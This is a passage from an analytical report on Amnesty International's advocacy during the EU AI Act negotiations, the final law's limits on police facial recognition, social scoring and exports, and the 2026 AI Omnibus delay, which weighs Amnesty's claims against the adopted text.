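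Hakobyan also complained that lawmakers were focusing "disproportionally" on the "existential threats" posed by AI instead of on discrimination that was already happening. In the same release, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute added that losing your livelihood because of a model's decision is existential for you. Amnesty did not name a lawmaker or provision that showed this imbalance, and it gave no reason to think that the dangers of more powerful systems were small. One law can address both problems, so the complaint makes more sense if it is about negotiators' time, which did run short in December.

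The day before the October trilogue, Amnesty and 11 other groups sent the rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, a letter, *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (Amnesty International, 2023). The groups warned that if a deal sacrificed the essential protections, two and a half years of work would have been "for nothing". That implies no law would be better than a weak one, though they did not ask the rapporteurs to walk away.

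Amnesty's letters and releases from these months do not mention meetings with the negotiators. Groups in the wider movement did meet negotiators. Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* describes an event in Parliament before the June vote, where members working on the Act met 20 groups from a coalition against biometric mass surveillance. EDRi spoke there, but Breyer's account does not name Amnesty. Several members promised not to accept a trilogue deal without a ban. Svenja Hahn, a liberal negotiator, told the groups that Parliament needed pressure on member states, because only Germany opposed the technology in the Council.

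Outsiders cannot tell what any of this changed, because the three institutions negotiated behind closed doors. Most of what is known comes from leaked Council papers and anonymous participants. The leaks show clearly what governments asked for, but reveal much less about what Parliament's team offered in return, or why. According to Statewatch, police forces have claimed credit for many of the Act's exemptions, but that claim is as hard to verify as any Amnesty might make about its role in the bans.

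### France, Germany and Italy

By November a different dispute, over foundation models, was threatening the whole law. These are large models, such as GPT-4, that developers can adapt to many uses. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, had proposed stricter rules for the most powerful ones. France, Germany and Italy wanted a code of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first. Parliament's negotiators would accept a code only alongside binding duties, including testing and cybersecurity rules for models that posed systemic risks. A meeting on 27 November ended without progress, as Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports.

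Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes the three governments' position to lobbying and notes that the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had all travelled to Europe to see leaders. France also had its own model developer, Mistral AI, to protect.

In an Amnesty International statement on 27 November, Callamard told France, Germany and Italy to stop delaying the talks. She called innovation versus regulation a "false dichotomy" and said technology companies had peddled it for years. She said little about foundation models and soon turned to facial recognition, policing and borders.

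Callamard's call for a law before the EU's term ended in 2024 was hard to reconcile with the statement in the October letter that a bad deal would be worthless. The deadline put the most pressure on Parliament, because it needed the law more. If the talks collapsed, there would be no EU-wide ban on live facial recognition, and governments that wanted to use it would lose very little.

On 29 November Amnesty and 14 other groups wrote to the governments, arguing that partial bans could legitimise the practices they were meant to limit (ENAR, *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act*, 2023). National ambassadors met that day. According to minutes obtained by Maggiore and colleagues, Denmark said any ban "must be proportionate" and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination, and the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took similar positions. At a meeting late that month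 Greece demanded that any ban exclude prisons and border zones. France, Italy and five other states wanted police to be able to use live facial recognition for a longer list of crimes.

### The export ban

Amnesty's main statement on exports, *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, is dated 5 December in its list of press releases, the day before the final round of negotiations began. The October letter had listed a ban on exporting prohibited systems as an achievement of Parliament's position. In the December statement, Hakobyan said that lawmakers were "seemingly ready" to let companies sell abroad what the EU considered too dangerous to use at home, and called this a "flagrant double-standard".

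In the statement, Amnesty repeated its June evidence on European suppliers to China and on Dutch cameras in occupied East Jerusalem, and linked the sales to China to the mass surveillance of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups. This evidence shows that European suppliers have equipped authorities that commit serious abuses, but the proposed ban may not have stopped them. A camera is not an AI system by itself, so a manufacturer could keep exporting cameras while the buyer got the recognition software elsewhere. Amnesty also did not name the firms that supplied China or describe what they sold in the statement.

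Amnesty did not report the lawmakers' reasons for resisting, but several objections are plausible. Chinese companies make their own surveillance technology, so a European ban might change little for Uyghurs. Firms could also move production abroad. France warned ambassadors in November that strict rules might drive companies to "regions where fundamental rights did not play a role". Finally, a separate EU law requires licences for some exports of surveillance technology, and governments could argue that the matter should be handled under that law.

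The first two objections are about consequences, but Amnesty also made a legal argument. In September it argued that states have a duty under international law to ensure that companies in their jurisdiction do not profit from abuses. That duty applies even if a competitor would make the sale.

The AI Act mostly bans *uses*, which creates a harder problem for an export ban. If emotion recognition is illegal in an office but legal at a border, the software itself is not illegal, and an export ban needs some way to decide which sales to prohibit. Social scoring is easier, because nobody in the EU could lawfully use a system built for the kind of scoring the Act prohibits.

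### The final round, 6 to 9 December

In a Council of the EU note of 24 November, the Spanish presidency set out what it thought governments would accept in the talks. It proposed accepting a ban on building face databases by indiscriminate scraping and narrowing the bans on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing. Governments would keep almost all their exceptions for the police. Police would register high-risk systems in a non-public database, and the EU's large migration databases would have until 2030 to comply.

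The presidency thought it "absolutely necessary" to offer Parliament some form of fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Council's position had lacked. It wanted a light version, limited to public bodies and private providers of services of general interest. Amnesty had been asking for such assessments since June 2021, so this was progress, even if governments now treated them as a concession to trade for police exceptions.

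The talks began on Wednesday 6 December. Euractiv reports that after 22 hours the negotiators had provisionally agreed on transparency rules for all foundation models and extra duties for those posing systemic risks, but disagreement over law enforcement forced a recess. An official who was in the room told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators were exhausted and had only started on the prohibitions at six in the morning, after negotiating all night. They resumed on Friday and reached a deal late that night. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, wrote in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023) that the talks took 37 hours in all.

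The disputes over foundation models and police powers affected each other through the timetable, though none of these accounts describes a direct trade of one for the other. Foundation models had taken up much of November and came first on the agenda, so negotiators were tired and facing a deadline when they reached the bans. Missing that deadline could have pushed the law past the European elections of June 2024, according to The Next Web's *Inside the EU’s tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023). The presidency also wanted to finish before Hungary took over the chair later that year.

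During the talks the Council tabled the text that Henning published, titled "Prohibitions – final deal". It would have let police use biometrics to sort people by race, religion or political opinion if the characteristic was directly linked to a specific crime. France had argued for allowing searches for a person wearing a political badge if that person was involved in violent extremism.

Parliament's team was divided. Henning, citing Euractiv's reporting, writes that Tudorache seems to have supported the Council's demands at least for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain. Benifei, also a Social Democrat, opposed the demands. The team eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands.

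On Friday, while the talks continued, 70 organisations, including Amnesty, and 34 experts published EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023). They called the governments' demands "extremist" and urged lawmakers not to trade away rights for a deal. By then Parliament's negotiators were choosing which of their bans to save. The table compares the two positions with the first reports of the outcome.

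| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Council text, December 2023 | First reports of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live RBI in public spaces | Full ban | Police may use it for certain victims, threats and suspects | Police exceptions remain |
| Retrospective RBI | Ban, except for police with a judge's approval | High-risk, no ban | Legal for finding people convicted or suspected of serious crimes |
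| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, borders, work and education | Ban in work and education only | Ban in work and education only |
| Biometric sorting by sensitive traits | Ban | Ban, except where linked to a specific crime | Parliament appears to have prevailed |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | Ban | Ban | Ban |

Parliament also accepted an exemption for military and defence uses, according to CEPA, and conceded on national security. A parliamentary source told Maggiore and colleagues that the national security battle "was one of the toughest and we lost it". On predictive policing, the Council's text prohibited little more than placing someone under criminal investigation *solely* because of a system's prediction, without reasonable suspicion or a meaningful human assessment. Almost any police force could avoid this ban by having an officer review the output.

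Still, the governments had made concessions on live facial recognition. Their text restored the word "imminent" for threats to life and safety, and left out the threats to health and critical infrastructure that they had added in 2022. It also limited searches for suspects to offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years, one more than the Commission had proposed, and replaced the arrest-warrant list with a shorter one. Parliament did not get its ban, but its refusal to accept any exceptions probably helped to narrow them.

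### Amnesty's response

Responding to the deal on 9 December, Amnesty International said the three institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance" across the EU. Hakobyan was disappointed that Parliament had given in to member states, and called the failure to secure a full ban on facial recognition "a hugely missed opportunity" to prevent colossal damage to human rights. Hakobyan again cited Amnesty's research abroad, including in Hyderabad, to argue that no safeguards can work.

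EDRi was less critical. Its policy adviser Ella Jakubowska said that "some human rights safeguards have been won", and called the biometric surveillance package "at best lukewarm", according to Common Dreams (2023). But she shared Amnesty's main worry that the EU had taken its first steps towards legalising live facial recognition in public.

"Greenlighted" overstates the legal effect, because the Council's text still let each member state decide whether to allow live facial recognition. The word is easier to defend as a political judgement, since a government that wanted such a law could now point to an EU text listing the acceptable purposes.

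Hakobyan also complained that companies could still export harmful systems, "including for social scoring, which would be illegal in the EU". Social scoring was a sensible example, because facial recognition, the technology at the centre of Amnesty's export campaign, would be legal for European police in some circumstances. Hakobyan was judging a provisional political deal, and officials still had weeks of technical meetings to write the final text.

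## The adopted law compared with the demands, 2024 to 2026

Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Governments approved it in May, and it entered into force on 1 August. In a statement by Amnesty International (2024) on the day of the vote, Hakobyan called the first rules of their kind a milestone but said the law "fails to take basic human rights principles on board". Hakobyan argued that the EU and its member states had put industry and the police ahead of people's rights. Hakobyan also objected that the Act did not ban the reckless use or the export of "draconian" technologies, gave migrants, refugees and asylum seekers less protection than other people, and lacked proper accountability and transparency.

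The EDRi coalition assessed the law against its demands one by one in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (3 April 2024). Hakobyan was one of 11 named contributors. The coalition welcomed the partial bans as a sign that the EU would draw red lines, but argued that their loopholes could instead make some biometric mass surveillance look legitimate. The table compares the campaign's demands with the Regulation as published in July 2024.

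| Subject | Demand | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live RBI | Ban in public spaces for all users, without exceptions | Ban for police, with three exceptions that each state may adopt; data protection law governs other users |
| Retrospective RBI | Ban | High-risk; police may not use it in an untargeted way |
| Predictive policing | Ban | Ban on predicting that a person will offend *solely* from profiling or personality traits |
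| Social scoring and welfare risk-scoring | Ban on both, for public and private bodies | Ban on social scoring by anyone; systems that decide on public benefits are high-risk |
| Emotion recognition | Ban | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |
| Migration | Bans on profiling, on forecasting used to stop people, and on RBI at borders | No specific ban; risk assessments and lie detectors are high-risk, forecasting is not listed |
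| Exports | Ban on exporting prohibited systems | No ban |
| National security | No blanket exemption | Systems used exclusively for national security are outside the Act |
| Self-classification as high-risk | Remove the provider's choice | Choice kept, except for systems that profile people |
| Impact assessments | Duty for deployers of high-risk systems | Duty for public bodies, private firms providing public services, and some lenders and insurers |
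| Public registration | Every use of a high-risk system | Public authorities register their uses, private deployers do not; policing and migration entries are secret |

The coalition's summary is accurate on most of these subjects, but it omits some protections in the final text from the European Parliament and the Council. The most important one limits self-classification. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a company selling software that ranks benefit claimants by fraud risk cannot exempt it. This removes much of the danger Amnesty warned about in September 2023.

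The coalition also wrote that public interest organisations could not complain to the authorities, but Article 85 gives that right to any "natural or legal person". The coalition described the ban on biometric categorisation as limited to workplaces and schools, but it applies everywhere to systems that infer a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data. The ban does exempt the sorting of biometric data in law enforcement.

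The published text is worse for Amnesty on borders than the table suggests. A recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) excludes prisons and border control from "publicly accessible spaces", much as Greece had demanded in November 2023, so the ban on live RBI does not cover many of the places Callamard's letter was about. *A dangerous precedent* (2024), by Amnesty and its partners in the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, called the result a separate legal framework for police, migration and national security authorities.

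### When police may use live facial recognition

Article 5 of the final law, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, keeps the Commission's three purposes for live RBI with some changes. It limits searches for victims to those of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, but extends searches for missing children to all missing people. The exception for threats still covers an imminent danger to life or physical safety and a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. When police search for a suspect, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years and be one of 16 listed in an annex, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and environmental crime. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

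As in the 2021 proposal, a member state must first pass a law allowing such searches. The police force must then complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system. Before each use, a court or an independent authority with binding powers must decide, on objective evidence, that the search is necessary and proportionate and that its duration, area and targets are strictly limited. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. They must also report every use to two regulators, and nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based on a match alone.

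These conditions are stricter than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no 24-hour limit and required no impact assessment. They do not address Amnesty's objection to the infrastructure.

Hungary was the first country to test the boundary between live and retrospective facial recognition. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and extended the use of facial recognition to petty offences, such as attending a banned march. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Police banned Budapest Pride, but a very large crowd marched on 28 June, and police later said they would not take action against attendees.

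Attending a march is not on the Act's list of offences, so live remote biometric identification for that purpose would be illegal. But Hungarian police send images to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official databases, and this could count as retrospective identification. Digital-rights groups argued that the process could be fast enough to count as live, since the Act's definition includes short delays. The case supports the objection to the word "real-time" in Amnesty's June 2021 letter, because a government could threaten to identify peaceful demonstrators and the ban would apply only if the institute compared the photographs quickly enough.

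Italy's dispute was about the exceptions. In the summer of 2026 its government prepared a decree on police use of facial recognition in public places. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026) reported a Commission spokesperson's response that the EU did not want AI to track people's daily movements in public and that this was "a clear ban". Government sources said Italy would keep respecting the Act, and a parliamentary committee postponed its vote. Magenta's *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported the Commission's view that using AI to monitor citizens would breach the rules.

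Italy's cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia*, 2026). *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) reports that the decree kept the basic scheme for facial recognition but added safeguards: a prosecutor and a judge would both check requests, no permanent biometric archive would be kept, and the privacy authority would have a stronger role. On 1 October, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported that Italy had begun using the technology.

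The spokesperson's phrase describes the general rule and leaves out the option the Act gives governments. Italy used that option, as the coalition had predicted in April 2024 when it wrote that the Act would pave the way for legalising live facial recognition. The Act also gave the Commission grounds to object, and the Italian government added protections after the Commission did so. So far, these events fit both Amnesty's account and that of the Act's defenders. The number of searches Italian judges refuse, and what the police do between approved searches, would be better evidence.

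Supporters of the decree cited results from abroad. il Giornale's *Controlli IA, braccio di ferro Roma-Bruxelles* (2026) presents England as the model, with 1,400 arrests already. Those arrests are a benefit if the suspects were dangerous and the police could not have found them otherwise. The total alone does not establish either point or show how many passers-by the cameras scanned for each arrest.

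### Welfare algorithms and the ban on social scoring

As the Commission proposed, the adopted Act bans social scoring only when the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated setting. *Coded Injustice*, Amnesty's November 2024 report on Denmark's benefits algorithms, used this clause to argue that the fraud-detection models of the benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, amounted to social scoring and were therefore banned. The agency rejected this. Amnesty asked the Commission to clarify which practices the ban covered.

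The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gave Amnesty part of what it wanted. One example of banned scoring is a welfare agency's use of AI to estimate the risk of fraud from characteristics with no apparent relevance to fraud, such as having a spouse of a certain nationality. Singling people out for extra inspections can count as unfavourable treatment. Agencies may still use relevant, lawfully collected data to look for fraud.

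On this reading, a model that compares declared income with tax records is legal, and one that raises a claimant's score for foreign nationality probably is not. Amnesty therefore has a good case against the Danish model that used nationality to find people who had moved abroad, though the agency could reply that ties to another country are relevant to whether someone has left Denmark. Its case against the agency's algorithms as a whole is weaker. The ban would probably cover the Dutch childcare model, which the coalition's 2021 proposals would not clearly have covered.

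The guidelines do not bind courts, however, and the Commission has since put similar systems in the milder, high-risk category. Its first review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), mentions algorithms that flagged housing-benefit recipients for fraud and led to "unnecessary investigations and rights violations". The report lists these algorithms among incidents that the high-risk rules probably already cover.

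A year after the bans took effect in February 2025, authorities had announced no enforcement action on any of them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Forum says the bans became enforceable in August 2025, when the provisions on penalties took effect, while the Commission says the enforcement rules apply from August 2026.

### The AI Omnibus

Most of the Act's protections for people on benefits or at a border depend on the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare, policing and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

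The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so keeping the original date would have raised costs without making the rules work. The standards were indeed late, but Amnesty and eight other organisations argued in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the EU should have provided guidance and funded the authorities instead of postponing people's protection.

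They also warned that the delay would encourage companies to sell systems before the deadline. The law does create this incentive, because a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

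The delay also affects facial recognition, because it postpones a rule on how police use retrospective RBI. The rule requires police to get approval, within 48 hours at the latest, for using it to search for a suspect or a convicted person, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect. A police force that already owns such a system may not have to follow the rule until August 2030, although data protection law still applies.

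The campaigners stopped the Commission from abolishing the public register entry for providers that declare a listed system not to be high-risk. The final law keeps the entry but deletes two items from it: the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. Lawmakers called this proportionate, since the provider must still document its assessment and authorities can ask to see it. Journalists and benefit claimants have no such power, and without the list of countries it is harder for them to find out which systems are in use where they live.

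The Omnibus also lets more companies and authorities process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The signatories' objection to this change is less convincing. They feared it would make such data a normal part of AI development, but an auditor needs some information about ethnicity to discover that postcodes are acting as a proxy for it, and Amnesty itself had called for a ban on such proxies in *Xenophobic Machines*. The law's strict limits on reuse and requirements to delete the data seem a better answer than excluding the data altogether.

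In March 2024, Amnesty International said that the AI Act failed on basic principles. Two years later, it urged Parliament and governments to reject the whole Omnibus because the proposal reopened "hard-won fundamental rights protections". The positions are compatible, since a weak protection can still be worth keeping, but Amnesty described the Act more favourably in the later one.

### The defence of the Act

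When Parliament adopted the Act, Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, called it the world's first binding law on AI. Its defenders could point out that no EU law had previously set specific limits on live facial recognition by police, and that a court must now approve each search. A recital calls the permitted situations "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined". They could also argue that a text without exceptions had little chance of becoming law, because the Council had voted for wider exceptions in 2022.

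Hakobyan's general charge that the Act ignores basic human rights principles is too strong, because Article 5 requires live RBI to be necessary, proportionate and approved in advance by a court. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an authority bases a significant decision on a high-risk system, even if an official makes the final decision. This addresses much of the problem that left the Dutch parents without answers.

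The charge about reckless use is partly right. The Act bans social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces outright, but a police force can avoid the ban on predictive policing by adding one relevant fact to a profile. Amnesty is right about exports, because the Act lets an EU company develop a system that is prohibited in the EU and sell it elsewhere, and the Omnibus did not change this.

Amnesty's complaint about migrants holds up best. The Act lets border guards use emotion detectors that it bars employers from using. Respondents to the European Commission's 2025 consultation asked for a ban on emotion recognition in migration, but the Commission replied that there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient. Those rules had not started to apply, so nobody could have produced such evidence. The Commission flagged the subject for further consideration, but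 judged that proposals to prohibit AI in migration management did not meet the threshold for a ban. Most member states consulted also saw no need to change the list, mainly because they had little experience with it.

In 2026, lawmakers used the Omnibus to add bans on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, with effect from 2 December 2026. The Commission had found many such incidents and concluded that the existing bans did not cover them. So the list of banned practices can grow quickly when governments agree on the harm, but they have not agreed on it for border technology or exports.

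The law's record on accountability is mixed. People can complain and ask for explanations, but police and migration authorities register their systems in a section the public cannot see. Amnesty's claim that the EU favoured law enforcement fits what governments demanded in the leaked negotiating papers. The clearest example is the national security exemption. According to a Council note in *Notat af 7/2-24 med orientering om vedtagelsen af AI Act* (2024), published by the Danish parliament (Folketinget), negotiators adjusted the exemption's wording to match other recent laws and left its explanatory recital exactly as the Council had written it.

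### Did the campaign change the law?

In April 2024 the coalition wrote that it had "successfully convinced EU institutions of the need for fundamental rights impact assessments", and had persuaded them to make deployers, as well as providers, register high-risk systems. Neither duty was in the Commission's proposal, and the coalition had asked for both in November 2021.

The order of events makes the claim plausible, but others wanted the same things. Academics also campaigned for impact assessments, and the Council had accepted registration by public authorities in its December 2022 position. The evidence is better for impact assessments. The Spanish presidency told governments in November 2023 that they had to offer Parliament some version of them, so Parliament's insistence mattered. It is harder to establish how far campaigners were responsible for that insistence, and the coalition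 offered no documents or testimony from negotiators to show it.

Independent research gives only general support for the view that campaigners influenced the law. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic study of the bans, says that AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and Access Now, along with the EU's data protection authorities and other official bodies, played an important role in safeguarding fundamental rights. It also notes that the adopted law contained more prohibitions than the Commission had proposed. It credits these groups collectively and does not trace any ban to a particular organisation.

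Amnesty's own contribution is even harder to isolate. It asked for mandatory impact assessments in a June 2021 letter to governments, five months before the coalition's statement, but it made most of its later demands jointly. The two demands that most set it apart, the export ban and the complete ban on facial recognition, both failed.
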